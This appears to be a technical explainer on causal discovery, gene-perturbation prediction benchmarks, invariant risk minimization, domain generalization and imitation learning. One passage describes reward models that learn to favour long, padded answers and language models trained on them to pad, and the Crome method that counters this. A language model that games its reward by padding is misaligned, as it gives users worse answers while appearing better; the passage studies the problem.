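| Graph | X and Y across all cells | X and Y among cells with the same Z | Genes that respond to a knockout of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Z → Y | Related | Unrelated | Y |
| X ← Z ← Y | Related | Unrelated | X |
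| X ← Z → Y | Related | Unrelated | X and Y |
| X → Z ← Y | Unrelated | Related | Neither |

Observational data can distinguish the collider in the last row from the other graphs, but can't separate the two chains and the fork. For example, one program, a chain, tosses a fair coin to get X, then copies X to Z and Z to Y, each with 90% accuracy. Another, a fork, tosses the coin to get Z and copies it to X and Y, each with 90% accuracy. Both programs produce records with the same distribution, in which X and Y agree 82% of the time. But if someone sets Z to 1, X equals 1 half the time in the chain and 90% of the time in the fork.

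The set of all graphs that imply the same independences is a *Markov equivalence class*. Two graphs belong to the same class if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no direct link. Unless the analyst also assumes something about the equations, observational data can at best narrow the graph down to its class, as the causal hierarchy theorem would lead us to expect. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) notes that interventions can shrink the class, which is why biologists hope to learn more from knockouts than from undisturbed cells.

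### The PC algorithm

The best-known method of causal discovery is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Suppose gene A activates genes B and C, and B and C each activate gene D. The algorithm takes records of the four genes in undisturbed cells and works as follows.

1. Draw a line between every pair of genes, six lines in all.
2. Delete the line between any two genes that are unrelated across all cells. Here there are none. B and C, for instance, vary together because A drives both.
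3. Delete the line between any two genes that are unrelated among cells alike on one other gene. B and C are unrelated among cells with the same level of A, so the line B–C goes.
4. Do the same for cells alike on two other genes. A and D are unrelated among cells alike on both B and C, so the line A–D goes.
5. Look for colliders. B and C have no line between them, but both have a line to D. If D were their common cause or a step between them, they would still have been related in step 3, when the algorithm grouped cells by A alone. D must therefore be a common effect, which gives B → D ← C.
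6. Give a remaining line a direction if the opposite one would create a cycle or a new collider. Here that leaves A–B and A–C without a direction.

The result is a class of three graphs. Either A affects both B and C, or B affects A and A affects C, or C affects A and A affects B. Knocking out A would show which graph is correct, because both B and C respond in the first, only C responds in the second, and only B responds in the third.

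PC assumes that the data include every common cause of the measured genes and that the graph has no cycles, although genes often regulate each other in loops. It also assumes *faithfulness*, which means that no two effects cancel out exactly. Suppose A directly lowers C by two units but also raises B by one unit, which in turn raises C by two. A and C then look unrelated, so PC deletes the line between them and later draws the arrow between B and C backwards. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) point out in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that faithfulness is untestable. With limited data, the independence tests also make mistakes, and a line wrongly deleted in an early step can cause errors in later ones.

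### Scores and continuous optimisation

Score-based methods give each graph a score that rewards a good fit to the data and penalises extra arrows. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs without cycles, far too many to check. *Greedy Equivalence Search* (GES) therefore repeatedly makes the addition that improves the score most, then removes arrows in the same way. It makes much the same assumptions as PC, and its usual scores are equal for all graphs in an equivalence class, so it can't distinguish them either. A variant called GIES also uses data from interventions. For cells where gene A is off, the score leaves out how well the graph predicts A, because the experimenter has set it.

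Continuous methods avoid the step-by-step search. NOTEARS, published in 2018, puts the strengths of all possible arrows among d variables into one table of weights, W, and adjusts them together, much as one trains a neural network. It makes the squared prediction error as small as possible subject to

tr(e^(W∘W)) − d = 0

Here W∘W is the table W with every entry squared, "tr" is the sum of a table's diagonal entries, and the exponential is the sum I + M + M²/2 + …, where M is W∘W. M² has a positive diagonal entry only if some variable can return to itself in two steps, M³ only if one can do so in three, and so on. If the graph has no cycles, only the d ones in I contribute to the diagonal sum, so the expression is zero. Any cycle makes it positive. DCDI, a later method, uses neural networks instead of linear equations and can learn from interventions.

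NOTEARS returns one graph rather than a class, so it must use something besides independences to determine the direction of its arrows. In some cases, such as when all equations are linear and the noise terms have equal variance, unlimited data provably determine the whole graph. If the equations are linear but the noise is normally distributed with unknown, unequal variances, the data generally determine only the class. Researchers were therefore surprised that NOTEARS and a similar method, GOLEM, came close to the true graph in simulations even when the variances were unequal.

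### When the variances reveal the order

Reisach and colleagues explained this by showing that variances in a typical simulation tend to grow from causes to effects, because each variable combines variation from its causes with noise of its own.

Suppose A has variance 1, and B equals A plus independent noise of variance 1, so B has variance 2. For the graph A → B, the squared error is 1 for A plus 1 for the part of B that A can't predict, a total of 2. For B → A, it is 2 for B plus 0.5 for the part of A that B can't predict, a total of 2.5. A method that minimises squared error correctly chooses A → B. But if A is recorded in units a tenth the size, its variance becomes 100, and the totals become 101 for A → B and 52 for B → A. The method now chooses B → A, although only the units have changed.

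Reisach and colleagues defined *varsortability* as, roughly, the share of cause-and-effect pairs in which the effect has the larger variance. A value of 0.5 means that variance gives no information about causal order. In their simulations, which followed common practice, varsortability averaged more than 0.94. They then wrote a deliberately crude method, *sortnregress*, that matched NOTEARS and GOLEM. It sorts the variables by variance and predicts each one from those before it, dropping weak predictors.

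Rescaling every variable to variance 1 made NOTEARS perform far worse, and sortnregress then did no better than starting from a random order. PC does not depend on units, so rescaling should not affect it. On a real set of protein measurements, varsortability was only 0.57. However, rescaling doesn't make simulated benchmarks safe, because correlations between neighbouring variables also tend to grow along a causal chain.

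### CausalBench: learned graphs and real cells

CausalBench uses real Perturb-seq data from two human cell lines, K562 (leukaemia) and RPE1 (retinal). Each dataset has about 163,000 cells, of which about 11,000 are undisturbed. Across the rest, 622 different genes are knocked down in K562 and 383 in RPE1. Each method outputs a list of arrows between genes. Some methods get only the undisturbed cells, and others get the knockdowns as well. CausalBench sets aside 20% of the cells for testing.

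Nobody knows the true graph, so Chevalley and colleagues scored the arrows in two ways. One was to look them up in databases of known interactions, which are incomplete and favour well-studied genes. The other was to use the test cells:

- For each predicted arrow from A to B, they measured how far a knockdown of A shifts the distribution of B's activity. The average over all arrows is the *mean Wasserstein distance*, and higher is better.
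- They also sampled pairs for which the graph has no path from A to B. The *false omission rate* is the share of these pairs in which a knockdown of A changes B after all, and lower is better.

Methods that learned from the knockdowns did no better overall than those that did not. GIES, for example, did not beat GES. In a ranking that combined the two measures, GRNBoost, which predicts each gene from the others with decision trees and has no basis in causal theory, came first for K562, and sortnregress came first for RPE1. The best method that used the knockdowns, a version of DCDI, came second and third.

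Interventions may still be informative despite this result. Most of the causal methods could not process all the genes at once, so the researchers split the genes into groups and ran each group separately. A gene in one group can then be a hidden common cause of two genes in another, which violates the methods' assumptions. Most causal discovery methods also can't represent feedback loops between genes.

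The researchers then ran a public contest, and the winning entries clearly improved on the earlier methods (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2025, *The CausalBench challenge*). One of the top performers, now known as Mean Difference, draws an arrow from gene A to gene B if knocking down A changes B's average activity. This uses the interventions directly, but it is also close to what the test measures, since the training and test cells have the same knockdowns. Mean Difference also can't separate direct from indirect effects, so if A affects B and B affects C, it tends to draw an arrow from A to C too.

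In *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, Sprengel and Velten (2026) looked for the point at which causal methods start to fail. They used a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of predicted arrows that are real) with recall (the share of real arrows found) and gives more weight to precision. On clean simulated data with ten genes, AVICI (a network pretrained on simulated graphs) scored 0.92, DCDI 0.90, Mean Difference 0.80, and a newer version of GRNBoost 0.53. These results suggest that the interventions clearly helped here.

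The advantage disappeared when Sprengel and Velten moved to 40 genes and added realistic measurement noise, including the many zero counts typical of single-cell data. Mean Difference then did best. DCDI did not finish within 48 hours on more than 50 genes. On real melanoma cells with 221 knocked-out genes, no two methods produced graphs that shared more than 4.8% of the arrows appearing in either, so at most one of the graphs can be close to the truth.

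Newer methods are designed to work at a larger scale. *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on gene network structure* (Brown, Tokolyi and colleagues, 2025) infers a network of 788 genes from the measured effects of knockdowns. *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling* (Lorch, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for causal relations between groups of genes that act together.

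### Predicting experiments nobody has done

A biologist may not need the graph if a model can predict what a new knockout would do. Researchers test this by leaving some genes' knockouts out of the training data and comparing the model's predictions for them with the measured results. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* introduced a neural network that predicts by relating each new gene to genes with similar known functions. The network did better than the alternatives its developers tried, including predicting no change. Other researchers adapted *foundation models* for this task, which are large networks pretrained on data from millions of cells, most of them undisturbed.

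Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep networks with very simple baselines. Their first test used data from an experiment that raised the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models were trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other half. The simple baseline predicted each pair's effect by adding the effects of its two genes. If a gene's activity, on a logarithmic scale, is 5.0 normally, 6.0 when researchers activate gene A and 5.5 when they activate gene B, the additive prediction for activating both is 6.5.

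All seven networks had substantially larger errors than this sum, which uses no data on pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested whether the networks could detect interactions, which are pairs of genes whose joint effect is not the sum of their individual effects. They found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones, and no network was better at detecting them than a baseline that always predicts no change.

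The second test concerned genes that the models had never seen knocked down. One baseline predicted the average result of all the training knockdowns, whichever gene was the target. The other was a linear model,

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

where Y holds the activity of each measured gene under each knockdown, and b is the average result. Each row of G describes a measured gene with ten numbers, chosen so that genes with similar responses get similar numbers. Each row of P describes a knocked-down gene by its own row of G, and the training data determine W. The model therefore assumes that genes which respond alike also have similar effects when someone knocks them down. None of the deep networks consistently beat the linear model or even the average.

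Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then replaced parts of the linear model with what the networks had learned in pretraining. Using gene descriptions from two foundation models did not consistently improve predictions over using those from the training data. The best predictions came from a linear model with P taken from knockdowns in a different cell line. This model's task was easier because those knockdowns included many of the same genes, but the result suggests that data on interventions are more useful here than data on millions of undisturbed cells.

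The study covers only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines. The researchers asked the networks' developers to check the study's code for errors. Others independently reached similar conclusions, including Wong, Hill and Moccia of Pfizer in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (2025).

### Disputes over metrics and data

Researchers disagree partly about what counts as a good prediction. Many knockdowns slow cell growth or cause stress, so they change the expression of some of the same genes. Predicting the average change across knockdowns captures these shared effects, and can therefore score well without revealing anything specific to a particular gene. *Systema* finds that such averages performed about as well as established methods on ten datasets, and proposes an evaluation that measures effects beyond the shared ones.

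The choice of genes also affects how well a method scores. In a November 2025 talk, Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber noted that noise can obscure the signal if a metric covers all genes, while a metric restricted to the genes that change most cannot penalise false positives. The choice of data can also make simple methods look better than they are. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen predicted each gene's most common response among the training knockdowns. This was right 62–80% of the time on curated data, but its accuracy collapsed on the full, unfiltered data.

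By late 2026 the comparison was still unsettled. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (November 2026) describes a growing body of work that questions whether foundation models are effective at this task. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, cites many benchmarks in which foundation models failed to beat simple linear baselines, but also several newer ones that found metrics on which foundation models do better. It considers the question open and recommends choosing metrics to suit the intended use. This is sensible because a drug developer looking for the few genes that a knockout affects needs something different from a small average error.

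Good predictions of effects also don't guarantee that a model can work backwards to causes. According to *How Far Can Linear Go?*, GEARS and the foundation model scGPT perform close to chance at identifying which gene's knockout produced an observed change in a new cell line. In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, Alwani and Wang fed the predictions of four deep models into causal discovery algorithms. They report that the models exaggerate effects and make the recovered networks worse.

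### MapPFN and PerturbPFN

Prior-data fitted networks, which learn from simulated causal models, have also been applied to gene knockouts. In *MapPFN*, Sextro, Kłos and Dernbach (2026) trained one on simulated gene networks. Unlike the causal networks described earlier, it takes the results of several knockouts as input, along with data from undisturbed cells, and predicts how cells would respond to another knockout. The knockout results narrow down which simulated networks could have produced the data. When the researchers left these results out, the predictions got worse on every metric.

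The table shows results on melanoma and leukaemia cells. "Error" is the error in the average activity of 50 genes, and lower is better. "Genes found" measures how well a method picks out the genes that really change, where 1 is a perfect score. STATE is a deep model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California.

| Method | Melanoma, error | Melanoma, genes found | Leukaemia, error | Leukaemia, genes found |
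|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict no change | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Average of training knockouts | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Linear model | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| STATE | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| MapPFN, simulated data only | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| MapPFN, further trained on real data | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

On melanoma, MapPFN with further training found the affected genes much better than any other method. Training on simulations helped a lot, since the same network trained only on real data scored 0.09. However, MapPFN's error was only slightly lower than that of predicting no change. The average and the linear model were weak baselines here, with nearly three times the error of predicting no change, so beating them means less than it would in Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' comparison.

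On the leukaemia dataset, MapPFN was hardly better than the baselines at finding affected genes, and its error was larger than if it had predicted no change. Only 23 of the 50 genes in that dataset were knockout targets and the rest were mostly downstream markers, whereas the simulated genes all regulate one another. Sextro and colleagues suggest that this difference is why the version trained only on simulations did so badly.

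*PerturbPFN* (2026) extends the approach to drugs. In its test, the network predicts the response to the highest dose of each of four drugs in three cell lines. It receives the effects of lower doses of the same drug, so the test is closer to extending a known dose-response curve than to predicting the effect of an entirely new intervention.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

In 2025 the Arc Institute held a public contest to predict the effects of gene knockdowns, and more than 1,200 teams submitted results. The organisers acknowledged in *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* that the models did not yet consistently outperform simple baselines. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes how the company led for a while with a type of regression first published in 1970, and finished 15th. The 14th-placed team used a small model that trained in minutes. One of its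 members, writing as pablormier in *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*, complained that the field lacks robust and biologically meaningful metrics.

Teams in the 2025 contest could learn from some knockdowns in the cell line used for testing. Under the rules in Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), models must instead predict the effects of knockdowns in six cell lines, given only undisturbed cells from those lines and a list of target genes. The data from each new line are purely observational, so any information about interventions has to come from other cells or from assumptions built into the model.

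## Coloured digits: training classifiers to ignore patterns that change

Like the models in the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge, image classifiers often have to work in settings that differ from those they trained on. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues imagine a classifier trained to tell cows from camels. In its training images, most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The classifier misclassifies cows on beaches because it has learned to classify the landscape.

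"Invariant Risk Minimization" proposes training on data from several *environments*. An environment is a setting, such as one country or one hospital, where conditions stay the same during data collection. If 80% of the cows in one country's photos stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass varies, but cows have the same shape in both. A learner that relies only on links that are equally strong in every training environment may also work in new ones.

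### A test with a known trap

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They prepared each image in three steps.

1. Label the image 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip the label with probability 25%. Even someone who reads every digit perfectly can then predict only 75% of the final labels.
3. Colour the digit red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colours with a probability that depends on the environment. This probability is 20% and 10% in the two training environments and 90% in the test environment.

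Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does in training, with an average accuracy of 85%, but it is right only 10% of the time in the test.

Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation, pools the data from all environments and minimises the average loss. The table compares it with the researchers' own method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), and with a classifier trained on grey images. The figures are averages over ten runs.

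| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training did much worse than guessing in the test environment. IRM recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though nobody had specified colour as the misleading feature. Its accuracy was still six points below that of the classifier trained without colour, but researchers can only remove a misleading feature by hand if they know what it is.

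### Why direct causes give stable predictions

An intervention on one variable leaves the equations for the others unchanged, so if environments differ only through interventions on variables other than the outcome, the outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way in all of them. In the introduction's hospital example, new prescribing habits would change the 58% recovery rate among treated patients, but not the recovery rates for each combination of severity and treatment.

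Effects of the outcome don't have this guarantee. Suppose exposure to a pollutant (X) damages people's lungs (Y), and the damage affects a lung test (Z). With everything measured from its average, let

Y = X + noise

Z = Y + noise

where both noise terms have variance 1 in two cities. Exposure has variance 1 in city A and variance 3 in city B, where some people live beside a factory. The table gives the best linear prediction of lung damage from each set of variables, with the variance of its error.

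| Predictors | City A | City B | Same in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, error 2 | 0, error 4 | No |
| Exposure | X, error 1 | X, error 1 | Yes |
| Lung test | 0.67Z, error 0.67 | 0.80Z, error 0.80 | No |
| Both | 0.5X + 0.5Z, error 0.5 | 0.5X + 0.5Z, error 0.5 | Yes |

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this idea into a three-step method for finding causes, called *invariant causal prediction*.

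1. For every possible set of predictors, including the empty set, test whether the regression coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in all environments.
2. Discard the sets that fail.
3. Report only the variables that belong to every remaining set.

In the example, exposure alone and exposure with the lung test both pass. Only exposure is in both sets, so the method correctly reports it as a direct cause and leaves out the lung test.

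If each test wrongly rejects a stable set at most 5% of the time, then at least 95% of the time the method reports only direct causes. The full set of direct causes is one of the sets tested, so step 3 can report a variable outside it only if the test wrongly rejects that set. Unlike the PC algorithm, the method does not assume faithfulness, but it does assume that no environment changes the outcome's own equation and that no hidden variable confounds the outcome with its causes. The main version also assumes linear equations.

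This caution means the method often reports nothing. If the cities differed only in how noisy their lung tests were, lung damage would have the same distribution in both. The empty set would then pass, and because it contains no variables, the method would report none.

Peters and colleagues tried the method on yeast, using 160 undisturbed samples as one environment and strains that each lacked one gene as the other. They held back the gene deletions needed to check each prediction. The method found eight cause-and-effect pairs that they could check, and six were correct. Only two of the eight strongest pairs from GIES were correct, and the same was true for a method based on PC. Random guesses would be right about 9% of the time. Eight pairs is a small sample, though, and when the researchers relaxed the required model fit, only 9 of 21 pairs were correct.

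The number of sets doubles with each extra variable, so in another of their examples, 13 variables about each school pupil gave 8,192 sets. An image has thousands of pixels, and no pixel causes anything in the way that exposure causes lung damage. IRM is an attempt to find stable predictors in such data.

### The objective and the penalty

IRM splits a network into two parts. The representation Φ turns an image into features, and the classifier w predicts the label from those features. If Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, the aim is to choose Φ and w to

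minimise Σ_e Rᵉ(w∘Φ), provided that w is the best classifier on top of Φ in every training environment

where w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. If Φ passes on only the colour, the best classifier should be 80% confident in one training environment and 90% confident in the other, so no single w is best in both. If Φ passes on only the shape, 75% confidence is best in both.

This problem is hard to solve directly, because checking the condition means finding the best classifier in each environment. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues let Φ produce the final score and reduce w to a single number that multiplies it, fixed at 1. They then minimise

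Σ_e [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative shows whether the loss in environment e would fall if all the predictions became a little more or less confident. It is zero if the confidence is right. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

A classifier that always follows colour with 85% confidence is overconfident in the environment where colour is right 80% of the time and underconfident where colour is right 90% of the time. The derivatives are 0.087 and −0.087, so the penalty, which is the sum of their squares, is 0.015 before it is multiplied by λ. A classifier that follows shape with 75% confidence has no penalty, but its log loss, summed over the two environments, is higher by 0.28. It therefore beats the colour classifier only if λ, which someone has to choose, is above about 19.

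### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when invariant risk minimization (IRM) succeeds, given unlimited data. In their model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation of others changes. When the observed data are a linear mixture of these features, and under mild conditions, the best IRM solution ignores the changing features if the training environments outnumber them, and otherwise uses some of them.

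For example, suppose an image's colour and background both predict its label, with equal noise. Colour has a strength of 2 and background a strength of 1 in one training environment, and these are swapped in the other. The sum of the two features has a strength of 3 in both environments, so it looks stable and IRM will use it. In a new environment where the strengths are −2 and −1, the sum points to the wrong label. A third training environment with strengths of 1 and 1 would have shown that the sum is unstable, because its strength there is only 2.

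The coloured digits were an easy test by this count, with two environments and one changing feature. In real photographs the light, background, camera and pose can all change, and a researcher may have data from only three or four places.

When the data are a non-linear function of the features, training on more environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that has almost no penalty and ignores the changing features on nearly all the training data, but uses them in any environment that differs enough from the training ones. If the changing features then reverse their relation to the label, the predictor gets nearly every case wrong. The proof shows that such a predictor exists and would look like a good solution, but not that training a real network would produce it.

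*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the practical penalty can fail even on very simple problems. The failures were easier to see in versions of the coloured digits where the label had a stable relation to colour but not to the digit.

### Ordinary training, carefully tuned

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with IRM and seven other specialised methods on seven image datasets. Each dataset is divided into environments, which in one dataset are photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid each environment in turn, trained on the rest, and tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method. With three repeats of the whole study, they trained 45,900 networks.

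They chose among the 20 combinations in three ways: by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, on a training environment left out entirely, and on images from the test environment. The last method is not available in real use. The table shows average test accuracy.

| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Ordinary training, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
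|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| A left-out training environment | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The figures for the digits are higher than the 17.1% above because they also include runs where the hidden environment was one of the two in which colour is a good guide.

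IRM had a clear advantage on the digits only when the researchers chose its settings using images from the test environment. The classifier that follows colour scores better on held-out images from the training environments, just as the dangerous pneumonia model scored better on held-out asthma patients. On the other six datasets, even with settings chosen using test images, IRM averaged 69.0% accuracy, compared with 70.7% for ordinary training.

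None of the specialised methods beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, and this held when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz later extended the comparison to fourteen algorithms. Their version of ordinary training also beat every result other researchers had published for these datasets. They credit a larger network, careful tuning, and *data augmentation*, which is training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of each image. Augmentation also builds in invariance, because someone who recolours images at random has decided in advance that colour should not matter.

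These results count against IRM as a general improvement, but most of the datasets do not test what it was designed for. A sketch of a dog looks different from a photo of one, but both show a dog, so the relation between image and label barely changes. Arjovsky and colleagues had expected ordinary training to do well when people label images by looking at them, because the labels then depend on the images in much the same way everywhere.

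### Causal features against all features

Tables of personal data allow a more direct test, because experts can say which features are likely causes. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they sorted the features by whether they were likely causes, drawing on published research, government sources and a doctor's advice.

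In the diabetes task, the training and test data came from people of different races. Nastl and Hardt counted four of the 25 features as clearly causal: sex, education, past smoking and marital status. A wider group of 17 "arguably causal" features added ones such as obesity and diet, which may affect diabetes but can also change because people act on a diagnosis. Six features, such as high blood pressure and heart disease, were probably effects of diabetes.

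The researchers trained standard and specialised models on each group of features, tuning each method with 50 trials. In all 16 tasks, the best model that used every feature was more accurate in the new environment than the best model that used only causal ones. The wider causal group also did better than the narrow one. Moving to the new environment reduced the accuracy of the causal predictors at least as much as that of the models using every feature, although causal predictors are supposed to be more stable. Where the researchers could test it, adding effects of the outcome to the causal features made predictions in the new environment more accurate.

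On the eight tasks that had enough training environments, IRM and similar methods generally did no better than standard models restricted to causal features. Invariant causal prediction and PC did not find a better set of causes than the researchers' wider group. The findings also held when the researchers moved single features from one group to another.

Nastl and Hardt stress that this does not contradict the theory, which is about the worst case. Using only direct causes protects a predictor against arbitrarily large changes in everything else, but gives up useful information when the changes are small. In the two cities, predicting lung damage from exposure alone always has an error variance of 1. Using the lung test as well has an error variance of

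0.25 + 0.25v

where v is the variance of the test's noise. This is 0.5 in both cities, where v is 1. In a third city with a less reliable test, v would have to be above 3 before leaving the test out gave better predictions.

### Were these the right tests?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object to how Nastl and Hardt chose the causal features. They looked at three of the tasks where causal predictors did worst by comparison, and found that many of the supposedly causal features were among the least stable. In the task of predicting income, the relation between income and place of birth or race changed a lot from one environment to another, while many of the non-causal features hardly changed. They argue that either some features were in the wrong group or unmeasured confounders were affecting the relation.

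This explains the results well but offers little help to someone who wants to use causal features. If careful researchers with expert advice cannot pick out the stable causes in ordinary datasets, others will struggle too. Checking each feature's stability would require data from several environments, and invariant causal prediction, which makes this check, brought no improvement.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case where causal features win. They generated the outcome from

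y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature and r is a list of other features. In training, s was 1. When s stayed at 1 in the test, the model with all the features did better, and when s became −1, the model with only x did better. As written, however, the equation computes y from r as well, so the other features are also causes, with an effect that reverses. The simulation shows the benefit of leaving out unstable features more than the benefit of leaving out non-causal ones.

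In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) derive a condition for fairly testing whether it helps to remove misleading correlations. The correlations must reverse, or become weak enough, in the new environment. In benchmarks that meet this condition, models with higher accuracy in training environments do not reliably have higher accuracy in new ones. A 2025 follow-up found that in most leading benchmarks, models that are more accurate in training environments are also reliably more accurate in new ones, which suggests that those benchmarks cannot show whether removing the correlations helps.

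A 2024 theorem links robustness to causal knowledge for agents that adapt well to a wide enough range of shifts, but the shifts in real datasets are often much milder. Using all the features therefore makes sense when only mild changes are expected. Restricting a classifier to causal features is more attractive when a feature's relation to the label might reverse and mistakes would be serious.

In June 2026, *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* took up the question for limited data. In *domain adaptation*, a learner also gets some data from the new environment. An analyst with plenty of labelled data from a third city could refit the prediction of lung damage there, so stable causes are most valuable when such data are scarce.

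### Learning the variables themselves

Invariant causal prediction needs a table with meaningful columns, and IRM looks for stable features without working out how they affect one another. *Causal representation learning* tries to use raw data, such as pixels, to recover both the underlying variables and the causal graph that connects them. From a video of a room, for example, it might recover each object's position and the lamp's brightness, and learn that the lamp affects the shadows.

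The main difficulty is that many sets of variables fit the same data. Suppose two hidden variables, A and B, are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and each image is some function of the two. Define

C = (A + B)/√2

D = (A − B)/√2

C and D are also independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the image is equally a function of them. So no number of images from this one environment can show whether A and B or C and D are the real variables.

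Interventions can help. Suppose that in a second environment an intervention raises the variance of A to 4 and leaves B alone. C and D then both have variance 2.5 and are no longer independent. If we assume that the intervention acted on only one variable, we can choose A and B over C and D.

In 2023 Chandler Squires and colleagues studied data that are a linear mixture of hidden variables, which also affect each other linearly. They proved that one intervention on each hidden variable is enough to identify the variables and their graph. If even one variable has no intervention, different models can fit the data equally well. Methods for non-linear data need further assumptions or more interventions. Even then, the learned variables come without names or units, so someone has to work out which one represents the lamp.

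Biologists can knock out genes one at a time, but few collections of photographs include a separate intervention on each cause of the pictures' appearance.

### Reward models that prefer long answers

With text, researchers can make the interventions themselves by rewriting it. This is useful for *reward models*, networks that score a language model's answers. Developers typically train a reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared, using the formula

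P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the score. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

Good answers are often longer and more neatly formatted than bad ones, so a reward model can learn to reward length and formatting, much as the digit classifier learned to follow colour. Suppose it gives one point for a correct answer and half a point for every hundred words. A wrong answer of 500 words then scores 2.5, while a correct one of 200 words scores 2. Training a language model on these scores will encourage padding. Using the reward model in this way therefore breaks the link between length and quality that held in the original comparisons.

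In 2025 Pragya Srivastava and colleagues introduced Crome, a training method for reward models. A language model first identifies the attributes that make an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites answers to make one of these attributes better or worse, which produces pairs where the reward model should prefer one version for a known reason. Crome also adds pairs that differ mainly in superficial ways and labels them as ties, so that the reward model learns to ignore superficial features without anyone having to list them in advance.

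Crome improved average accuracy by up to 5.4% over standard training, and by up to 13.2% in one category, on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The method depends on the language model that rewrites the answers. If that model tends to add words whenever it makes an answer more accurate, the new pairs will again link length with quality.

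## Imitating a driver: what goes wrong when a learner acts

A reward model's bias toward long answers causes most of its harm when developers train another model on the reward model's scores. A learner that drives a car has a similar problem, because its actions change the inputs it receives next.

The simplest way to train such a learner is *behavioural cloning*. A recording stores what an expert saw and did at each moment. A network learns to predict the action from the observation, then takes the actions it predicts. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the road and the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, and drives badly. The same network learns to brake for pedestrians if the dashboard is covered.

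Suppose a recording has 1,000 video frames, and the driver brakes in ten separate stretches of ten frames each. In every frame, the light shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each stretch and the first frame after it, so it makes 20 errors and is 98% accurate. A rule based on pedestrians might be 95% accurate, because drivers brake for other reasons too. A learner will therefore pick the light rule, which will also score higher on held-out frames from the same driver. But on the road, the light comes on only after the learner itself brakes. Since the learner waits for the light before braking, a car that sets off with the light off never brakes.

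### More information, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues tested this on five standard control tasks: a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill (MountainCar), a simulated one-legged robot (Hopper) and three Atari games. For each task, they trained two networks on the same demonstrations, but one also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small digit on the screen. Both networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. But when they had to act, the network with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the other or never caught up. In Pong, it played worse even though it predicted the expert's moves better.

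The researchers added the misleading variable themselves, but they also cite an experiment in which the extra information was natural to include. Dequan Wang and colleagues trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without a record of the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving | 0.834 | 0.989 |
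| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions needed | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

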